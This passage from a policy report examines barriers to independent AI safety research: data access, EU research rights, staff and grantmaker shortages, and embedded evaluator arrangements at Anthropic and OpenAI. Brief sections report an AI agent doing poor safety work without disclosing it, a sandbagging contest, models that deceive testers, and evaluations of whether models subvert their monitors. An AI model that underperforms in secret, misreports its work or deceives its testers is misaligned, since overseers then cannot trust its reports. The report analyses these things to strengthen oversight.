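Companies have by far the largest collections of conversations, and they sometimes publish summaries. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities used AI to classify more than a million conversations so that no person had to read them. By mid-2025, over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. But the sample left out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions make sense for an economic study, but a safety researcher might be most interested in the teenagers and the banned accounts.

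Independent collections of conversations are smaller or less typical. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free use of OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations, and gathered about a million. Other researchers can download and read these, but not the conversations OpenAI holds. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site for developers, and needed no account, so it probably attracted many technical users and some people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names.

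Organisations can also study their own staff. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) used 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff to estimate how much a coding agent might raise their productivity. METR did not need a company's permission, but its employees are specialists in AI, so the result may not hold for an ordinary software firm.

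Even a complete set of conversations would not settle whether chatbots make people lonelier, because the logs do not record how lonely each user is. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues therefore asked 981 volunteers to use ChatGPT for four weeks and surveyed them. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier at the end. The volunteers chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. A researcher could learn more by repeatedly surveying thousands of ordinary users and, with their consent, linking their answers to their logs, but only the company that runs the chatbot can make that link on a large scale.

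### Reasons for secrecy, and ways around them

Companies have different reasons for withholding each kind of data. Conversations contain medical problems, family quarrels and business plans, and removing names does not always hide who wrote them. Training records can help a competitor. A list of training documents could help authors and publishers sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit over pirated books. A detailed report on a failed safeguard could show attackers how to defeat it.

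These concerns are all real, but a company can also use them to avoid embarrassment. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), a set of conference notes, reports that social media platforms have argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, while the platforms themselves sold the same data to paying customers.

One answer to the privacy problem is to publish only aggregates. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

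1. An AI model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. An AI model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few users.
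5. An AI model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio, a system that groups conversations, on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They then applied it to a million real conversations with Claude. In real traffic, Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked innocent by itself, and the pattern became visible only when Clio grouped them.

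The fourth step protects privacy but can hide what a safety researcher is looking for. If the minimum is 1,000 users and 40 people are asking for help with a pathogen, the step removes their group. Anthropic's staff also choose the questions and the minimum group size, so an outsider reading the published summary can't lower the minimum or ask a different question.

Secure research rooms allow more flexible work. Researchers analyse individual records inside a controlled system and can take out only approved results. Chatterji and colleagues used one to combine ChatGPT data with information about users' jobs, and could see results only for groups of at least 100 people.

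A company can also run the researcher's analysis itself, without sharing the records. The researcher writes a program and tests it on invented records with the same format. The company runs the program on the real records, checks that the results don't identify anyone, and sends the results back. This suits a question that the researcher can specify precisely in advance. It works less well for exploring unfamiliar data, because every new idea means another request.

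These methods protect privacy much better than they protect trade secrets. A company can report that 3% of conversations concern loneliness without exposing anyone, but a summary of a training record may itself be the trade secret. OpenAI's 13 loss figures contain no personal information, yet publishing them still put the company at some competitive disadvantage. The same problem led Anthropic to redact parts of METR's assessment.

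### A legal right to platform data

Researchers who study social media have faced similar refusals for years, and the European Union has given them a legal right to some of the data. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of its population. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes that Article 40 of the Act offers researchers. They can apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can see. For data that isn't public, they must convince a national regulator, which then requests it on their behalf.

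The second route has strict conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The research must concern "systemic risk" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, and applicants must make the results public free of charge. A team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one.

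The right has produced little so far. Bruns reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved a single request for non-public data. By then the route had been open for more than ten months. Regulators examine each application closely and send it back for several rounds of changes. Most platforms have their European base in Ireland, so one regulator makes most of the final decisions. Access to public data has been uneven, because platforms disagree about what counts as public and some respond slowly. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

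Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called these superficial. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026) that platforms exploit this by offering only ready-made datasets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. That would seriously limit research on chatbots, where the most useful evidence is often the wording of a conversation.

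Article 40 now applies to at least one chatbot, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. The Act has no category for AI systems, but ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web. A designated company has four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties begin around December 2026. A university team could then ask for records of, for example, how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis and how often its safeguards fail. OpenAI might object that the designation covers only searches and not private conversations, and no regulator has yet had to decide this. Researchers probably couldn't get records of training runs, because it is hard to present a loss curve as evidence of systemic risk in the EU. The rules don't cover chatbots with too few users to be designated, however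 capable they are.

The Commission is now reviewing the Act and must finish by November 2027. On 4 December it gave the public six weeks to comment (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). Researchers who want the definition of "data" to include conversations, or want a separate category for AI systems, have until mid-January to say so.

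## The case that skilled people are the constraint

People who think skill is the main constraint argue that extra money and access to models achieve little without more people who can choose a question worth answering, lead the work and notice when a result is wrong. In the sandbagging contest that AISI helped to run, for example, the blue team had the weights of all five models and still misjudged three of them.

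The term "talent shortage" lumps together newcomers, experienced researchers, the mentors and managers who supervise others, and the assessors who decide which projects get grants. The field has plenty of newcomers, but the other groups are small and draw on many of the same people. Someone who can lead a research project can often also mentor a junior researcher or judge a proposal, but can't do all three at once.

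### More newcomers than places

Roughly 600 people did technical work at AI safety organisations in September 2025, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical problems. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. All these figures are partly guesses based on organisations' websites, and they leave out many academics who study safety but don't call it that. If they are right, technical staff grew by about a quarter each year.

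Interest in joining has grown much faster. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) estimated that applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, were growing by 70% a year. Later figures are consistent with this, as MATS had 460 applicants in summer 2023 and MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 for summer 2026, when it made about 120 offers. Places only doubled over that period, so the acceptance rate fell from 13% to 5.5%. Other programmes are similarly selective. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places.

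Most people who get into MATS seem to stay in the field. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations that are still active. Some would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV, so part of its value is that it helps employers recognise people who were already good. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey.

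### Too few people to supervise them

MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, MATS would need about 100 more mentors to double its intake, and paying fellows more would not recruit them.

In its interviews, MATS Research found that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, but a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who they are. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that people who could own and lead a piece of work were the hardest to find.

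A made-up example shows why this shortage is slow to clear. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each of whom can train three people over four years, and one trainee in three becomes a supervisor. After four years the field has 200 supervisors, growth of about 19% a year. Doubling every salary would not change this unless the higher pay attracted supervisors from other fields.

Research managers should be easier to recruit from other fields. The career advice group 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). The job takes management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with safety research, and people who care about AI safety tend to want to do the research themselves. But a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches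 could do the job well if they learned something about the field.

### What public institutes can pay

Public institutes compete for staff with frontier companies, which pay the highest salaries. UK AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, listed expected pay of £85,000 to £95,000. The role involved studying whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. Anthropic listed a post in its London alignment team at £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares.

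The American figures below are for comparison and come from UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, a listing by the nonprofit Truthful AI, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026).

| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, London | Research scientist or engineer, expected level | £85,000–£95,000 |
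| UK AISI, London | The same, highest level | £145,000 |
| Anthropic, London | Research engineer, alignment | £250,000–£270,000, plus shares |
| UC Berkeley | Assistant research scientist, AI safety | $124,200–$156,000 |
| Truthful AI, Berkeley or remote | Research scientist | $150,000–$275,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Researcher | $150,000–$400,000 for most |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Research engineer or scientist, alignment | $350,000–$500,000 |

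The posts don't match exactly, and Anthropic may expect more experience than AISI does, but someone at AISI's highest level would earn £105,000 less than the bottom of Anthropic's London range. AISI's pension contribution of 29% narrows the gap only a little because it applies to base pay, which is about half the total. American nonprofits with rich donors come much closer to matching company salaries, though not company shares.

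In its job advertisement, AISI also promises early access to several unreleased frontier models, ample compute and direct influence on policy. An institute that lost its access to models would probably find it harder to hire as well. AISI candidates go through up to six selection stages and a security check, which gives faster employers time to make an offer first.

The House bill to make CAISI, the US testing centre, permanent would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, although Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor acknowledged the right number was not yet clear. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considers CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office too small to do even their basic work without outside experts, and made five grants in the first half of 2026 partly to give regulators more capacity. Agencies can hire contractors, but contractors come from the same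 small pool of experts, so each one who tests models for a government has less time for research.

### From AISI to Resolution

The founding of Resolution in June 2026 shows how quickly a well-funded nonprofit can take experienced people from a public body. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had held the same post at AISI. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and other members of that team also joined. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. They included Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured university post to do this work.

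Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A later job advertisement, *Operations Staff*, describes an organisation growing to more than 60 in six months. The salary is $198,000, about £148,000 at October's exchange rate. Resolution's operations staff can therefore earn slightly more than a researcher at the top of AISI's scale, although living in Berkeley is expensive.

Pay may not have influenced any of the founders. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for moving back to California, calls AISI "my favourite job to date" and plans to stay on as an adviser. The pay gap matters more when AISI tries to replace them. Irving invites experienced research directors to apply for the vacant job, and anyone good enough to get it could presumably earn much more at Resolution.

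By August, two months after Resolution's launch, AISI considered a programme like the Alignment Project unlikely in 2026. The departures may have been unrelated, since ministers had also just moved AISI to another department. But another round would need people like those who left, because AISI's own researchers help shortlisted teams with their proposals.

Resolution's founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was already making it hard to spend the available money, and that they might worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same pool. They also don't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. Moving a senior researcher from AISI to Resolution leaves the field the same size. The move could still produce more research if that person has more compute and fewer government meetings, but AISI has to find another supervisor for its junior staff.

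### Fellowships that companies pay for

Frontier companies employ many of the people who could be mentors, and some now have them mentor newcomers. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company and about $15,000 of compute a month. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. Anthropic earlier reported higher figures for the first cohort, with over 80% having produced papers and over 40% having joined the company. The publication rate may have fallen only because recent fellows are still writing.

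Anthropic's fellowship is clearly a recruitment channel for the company, but it may still enlarge the outside field. Suppose that of 100 fellows, 35 join Anthropic, 40 join outside groups and 25 leave AI safety (the last two numbers are invented). The outside field grows if fewer than 40 of the 100 would have joined it without the fellowship, and shrinks if more would have. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows into safety work elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many. MATS counts more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as AISI and several nonprofits, so its total doesn't show how many work outside the AI companies.

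Fellows who join a company still work on safety, so the total amount of research may rise either way, but it may not become more varied. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, in line with the company's priorities. Irving thinks safety teams inside companies choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Irving once believed most important safety work belonged inside the companies, but now calls that "a bad take".

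OpenAI began a similar pilot in September 2026, offering fellows a stipend, mentors and credits for using its models (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows have no access to its internal systems, so they can study only what a paying customer could also use, but the program does give newcomers some of the supervision they lack.

### Thirty to sixty grant assessors

A foundation with a billion dollars needs people to decide where the money should go. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. They direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At that level, the same number of people would each direct an average of $17 million to $33 million a year.

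Coefficient Giving's staff made the same case in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They expected to direct about $1 billion to AI that year, and they thought a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first twelve months. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. They had also started to design new organisations and look for founders, which takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications. To free up that time, they closed an open call for proposals. So a funder with plenty of money can still turn applicants away because it has too few people to assess them.

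This was a recruitment notice, so its writers had a reason to make the job sound important. The blogger Scott Alexander wasn't convinced. He named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary assessors who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If they do it well, Coefficient should be able to do the same.

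The reply from Coefficient listed several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants a wider mix of funders, and other funders have less to give.
- It could do useful work with more money, but Coefficient expects better value elsewhere.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and nobody at Coefficient has had time to check.
- It is waiting in a queue for assessment.

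Only the last two are shortages of assessors. Coefficient could probably ease both by giving trusted organisations larger, longer grants, so that staff don't have to reassess these organisations so often.

Alexander also complained that employers in the field appeal for applicants and then turn away nearly all of them. Hazell had suggested in an earlier comment that assessors needed about six years of relevant experience. Coefficient replied that it often hires people straight from university, but can take on only so many before it needs more managers. Its shortage of assessors is therefore partly due to a shortage of supervisors, which also limits MATS and the research groups.

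### Able applicants without jobs

Others think the field has enough good people and too few organisations to employ them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to move into the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a post. A hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go further. Yet posts stay open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk choosing the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

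Employers have some reason to be careful, because some candidates couldn't discuss in interviews the experience on their own CVs, which AI tools had apparently tailored to the job, and some people with impressive records did badly in trials. The evidence comes largely from applicants who responded to an earlier article on the same problem, so it probably overrepresents frustrated applicants. The same strong candidates also apply to many employers. If ten organisations each see 20 good applicants, the number of good people looking for work could be anywhere from just over 20 to 200.

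The argument dates back to at least 2021, when people in the field were asking online why donors had money for AI safety that they couldn't spend. Some wanted more training schemes and research groups. Others wanted to fund almost anyone with an honest interest and accept many failures. Sceptics warned that large sums would teach researchers to please funders, because nobody could yet say reliably which work was good. By 2023 money was tighter. The founder of a new organisation guessed that there were between two and 20 able applicants for every place, and proposed giving small, fairly junior teams $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a trial year so that they could learn to lead research by doing it.

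Funding has grown a great deal since then. Coefficient alone expected to direct more to AI in 2026 than all of AI safety received in most earlier years. Smaller donors have grown too. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy more than doubled its giving in 2025, to over $60 million. MATS has places for twice as many fellows as in 2023 and is now trying to double its staff. The growth in funding makes the proposal for junior teams look more affordable. At $200,000 per person, 100 teams of four would cost $80 million, half as much as the Resolution grant. Many teams would fail, but their members could then join the successful ones with a year's experience. The obstacle is finding enough assessors to choose the teams and enough senior researchers to advise them.

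Absorptive capacity, the amount of extra money a field can spend well in a given period, puts a rough limit on new funding. Suppose each additional researcher costs $400,000 a year, including overheads and modest computing. The lowest of the three earlier projections of new philanthropic money for AI safety, $80 million a year, would pay for 200 more researchers, which is already more than the 150 or so that technical organisations would add in a year at their recent rate. The highest, $800 million, would pay for 2,000, more than three times the technical workforce of 2025. No plausible hiring effort could find that many good people in a year, so a donor who wanted to spend the money quickly would have to spend it on something other than people's time.

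### AI agents as researchers

Resolution hopes to buy AI labour to do much of the mathematics and experimental work, while experienced people decide what is worth pursuing. When it launched, its founders said that coding agents had recently become good enough to run experiments and that frontier models had begun to do research-level mathematics, including settling a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Resolution plans to test theories and experiments against each other, so that researchers have two chances to catch false progress.

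If this works, a few good research leads could direct many agents, and compute would limit output more than hiring does. Resolution's fundraising plan reflects this. The organization aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the approach worked, largely to pay for using models.

The founders were not confident that automation would arrive in time. They wrote in June that models still lacked the best human researchers' judgement about what theorems to prove and what experiments to run, which people learn through long experience and close mentoring. MATS Research's interviews suggest that agents have so far made experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code from an agent, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within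 two to five years. But many juniors become seniors by doing that work, so automation could reduce the supply of supervisors while increasing the need for them.

The gain depends on how much checking the agents' work requires. In a hypothetical example, a project takes 15 weeks of a researcher's time, with ten spent running experiments and five spent choosing the question and checking the results. Agents cut the ten weeks to one, but their work needs three more weeks of checking. The project now takes nine weeks, so the same staff can complete about 1.7 times as many projects. Another six weeks of checking would eliminate the gain.

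Checking matters even more if an agent can do poor work without disclosing it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research. A research group could make up for lower output by buying more compute, but the lack of disclosure does more harm, because a research lead who doesn't know that an agent did poor work may conclude that a good idea has failed and drop it. Resolution's plan to combine theory with experiment offers only partial protection, because a proof checker can confirm that a finished proof is correct but can't reveal that the agent abandoned a better approach. An experienced researcher has to suspect that the result should have been better and look into it.

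Agents would also make outside researchers more dependent on frontier companies. Resolution expects the most capable models to sometimes be unavailable to the public for long periods, and companies may share them only with groups that have strong security. It became a large organisation partly to spread the cost of that security over many projects. A small university group that can afford compute might still have to use weaker agents.

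## Whether companies will grant outsiders the access they need

Frontier companies let outsiders study their models in several ways, from free use of an API to working in the company's office. They offer all of these voluntarily. Thousands of researchers could use the most limited kind of access, but the most extensive kind has probably reached only a few dozen people.

### Free credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give researchers credits for their commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of credits to people studying the responsible use of AI. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program was for work on AI safety and alignment, and Google offered academics credits for its Gemini models. Recipients use the models much as paying customers do. They can generally publish without the company's approval, but the company can close their accounts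 if they break its rules.

In a hypothetical example, a university group asks a model 2,000 questions ten times each, at two cents an answer. The test costs $400, so a $1,000 grant pays for it on two models. If the group instead has an agent attempt 2,000 long tasks at $5 each, one run costs $10,000 and the grant covers a tenth of it. More credits would solve that problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company's limits on how often customers can send requests may also leave testers with too few answers for a statistically significant result. The company could raise those limits for approved researchers.

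In the earlier formula, credits lower the cost per project, so the same budget pays for more projects, but they don't add access places. A group testing whether its lie detector works on a closed model needs to read the model's internal activity, and even $1 million in ordinary credits would buy only answers to prompts. Credits also don't guarantee that the model will stay the same. A company may replace it halfway through a two-year grant, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the first year's experiments.

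### Models with fewer safeguards

Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. A model may refuse to answer a biologist designing a vaccine because a terrorist could ask the same question. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a special access programme that gave vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5. In February 2026 it began a similar scheme for security specialists, who must prove their identity.

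These schemes mainly serve people who use a model as a tool. Someone who studies the model itself, for example to measure how much it could help a novice make a pathogen, might also benefit but would have to qualify under rules designed for other purposes. Approved users get fewer refusals but still only black-box access.

Safety evaluators get less restricted models through separate agreements. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the public report. OpenAI could therefore have held up a report it disliked, though METR did not suggest that it did.

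Few organisations have had this kind of access. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside groups had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked which groups these were, OpenAI named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* later drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought.

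### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a nearly finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that such tests could not have caught it. A model can also cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. Whether anyone notices depends partly on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't examine by sending prompts to the finished product.

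In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

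METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can disclose when a redaction matters. In its November assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but redactions removed most of its key evidence, so even a right to narrow redactions can keep a great deal of evidence from readers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for that assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

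Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October Anthropic was also in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI took a different approach. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations, and each agreement covers a particular subject.

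Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed assignment. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. If all six work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic's research. Apollo will check whether training encouraged subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

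Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

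METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This looks like white-box work on a closed model, which no outside evaluator had tried as of January 2026. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work more than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

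| Evaluator | Team and time | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team | Its own risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
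| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs | Its own report, after any redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
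| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a lot. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives its testers in 1% of cases and an internal one does so in 10%. The public would learn only the first figure, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, would see both.

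OpenAI can also ask evaluators to wait before publishing so that it has time to fix problems, according to the principles it published in September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding about how fast models are improving, which the company can't fix and which readers may need soon.

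OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

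Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a cover-up would probably be reluctant to speak on these terms. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

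OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If the terms are much the same then, it will be hard to believe that OpenAI limited access only because the programme was new.

### Testing without permission

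Researchers can test a publicly sold model without an agreement with the company, but they may break the company's rules. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids them to get around its guardrails to produce harmful output without permission. Someone measuring how often a determined user can extract dangerous instructions has to get around these protections, and the company's monitoring software may not distinguish that researcher from an attacker.

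The most likely penalty for outside testers is a closed account, which can end a project. In December 2023, the image generator company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing how closely its pictures copied scenes from films.

Prosecution is much less likely, but the law is unclear enough to worry a university's lawyers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy might not cover someone who studies whether a chatbot gives suicidal users bad advice, since bad advice isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing. In Britain, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for researchers.

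In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour for research done in good faith. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting problems, and not to close their accounts. To stop attackers from posing as researchers, an independent body such as a university could vet people in advance, or the company could give reasons for a ban and hear appeals. The promise not to close accounts probably matters more day to day, because protection from a lawsuit doesn't help a researcher who can no longer use the model.

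OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research. They designed these policies mainly for conventional flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data, and in 2025 the policies gave less certain protection to people testing what a model will say. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard wording for a safe harbour that covers AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

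A full safe harbour would require little of companies and would make much black-box research less risky, but it would not give anyone deeper access.

### Companies choose their examiners

METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. It is the only organisation with embedded teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI's other three teams are as large as Apollo's, about 30 people have, or will soon have, embedded access at the two companies. Roughly 600 people did technical work at AI safety organisations in 2025, so that is about one person with embedded access for every 20 of them.

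A company that picks its own examiners may avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

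Gyges wrote this criticism a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which answer part of it. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, and METR used that freedom in May to publish its view that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports was inadequate. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, which suggests that the company was not punishing criticism.

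But this is evidence only about an organisation that Anthropic had already chosen. Nobody outside knows which groups asked for similar access and didn't get it. Gyges is also right that METR has no power of its own. Anthropic could end METR's access, with some damage to its reputation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. OpenAI has kept more control over its evaluators by deciding what each can study and by approving the individual staff Transluce sends.

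The advantage of concentrating access is that an organisation with access to several companies can compare them. METR could not have written its report on four companies' internal models without such access. But if METR's staff share a mistaken assumption, it may affect what the public learns about all four.

Other researchers could catch such mistakes if they could see the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra also thinks rival companies would learn from this evidence how to make their systems safer.

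Redactions limit what outsiders can see. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business, innovation, science and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment, and the company declined. He wrote back on 4 December to request a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A university group has little chance of seeing evidence that a committee of MPs has trouble getting.

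### Security and staff time

Companies reply that every additional outsider creates a risk of leaks. The concern is legitimate, because attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key it used for public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security.

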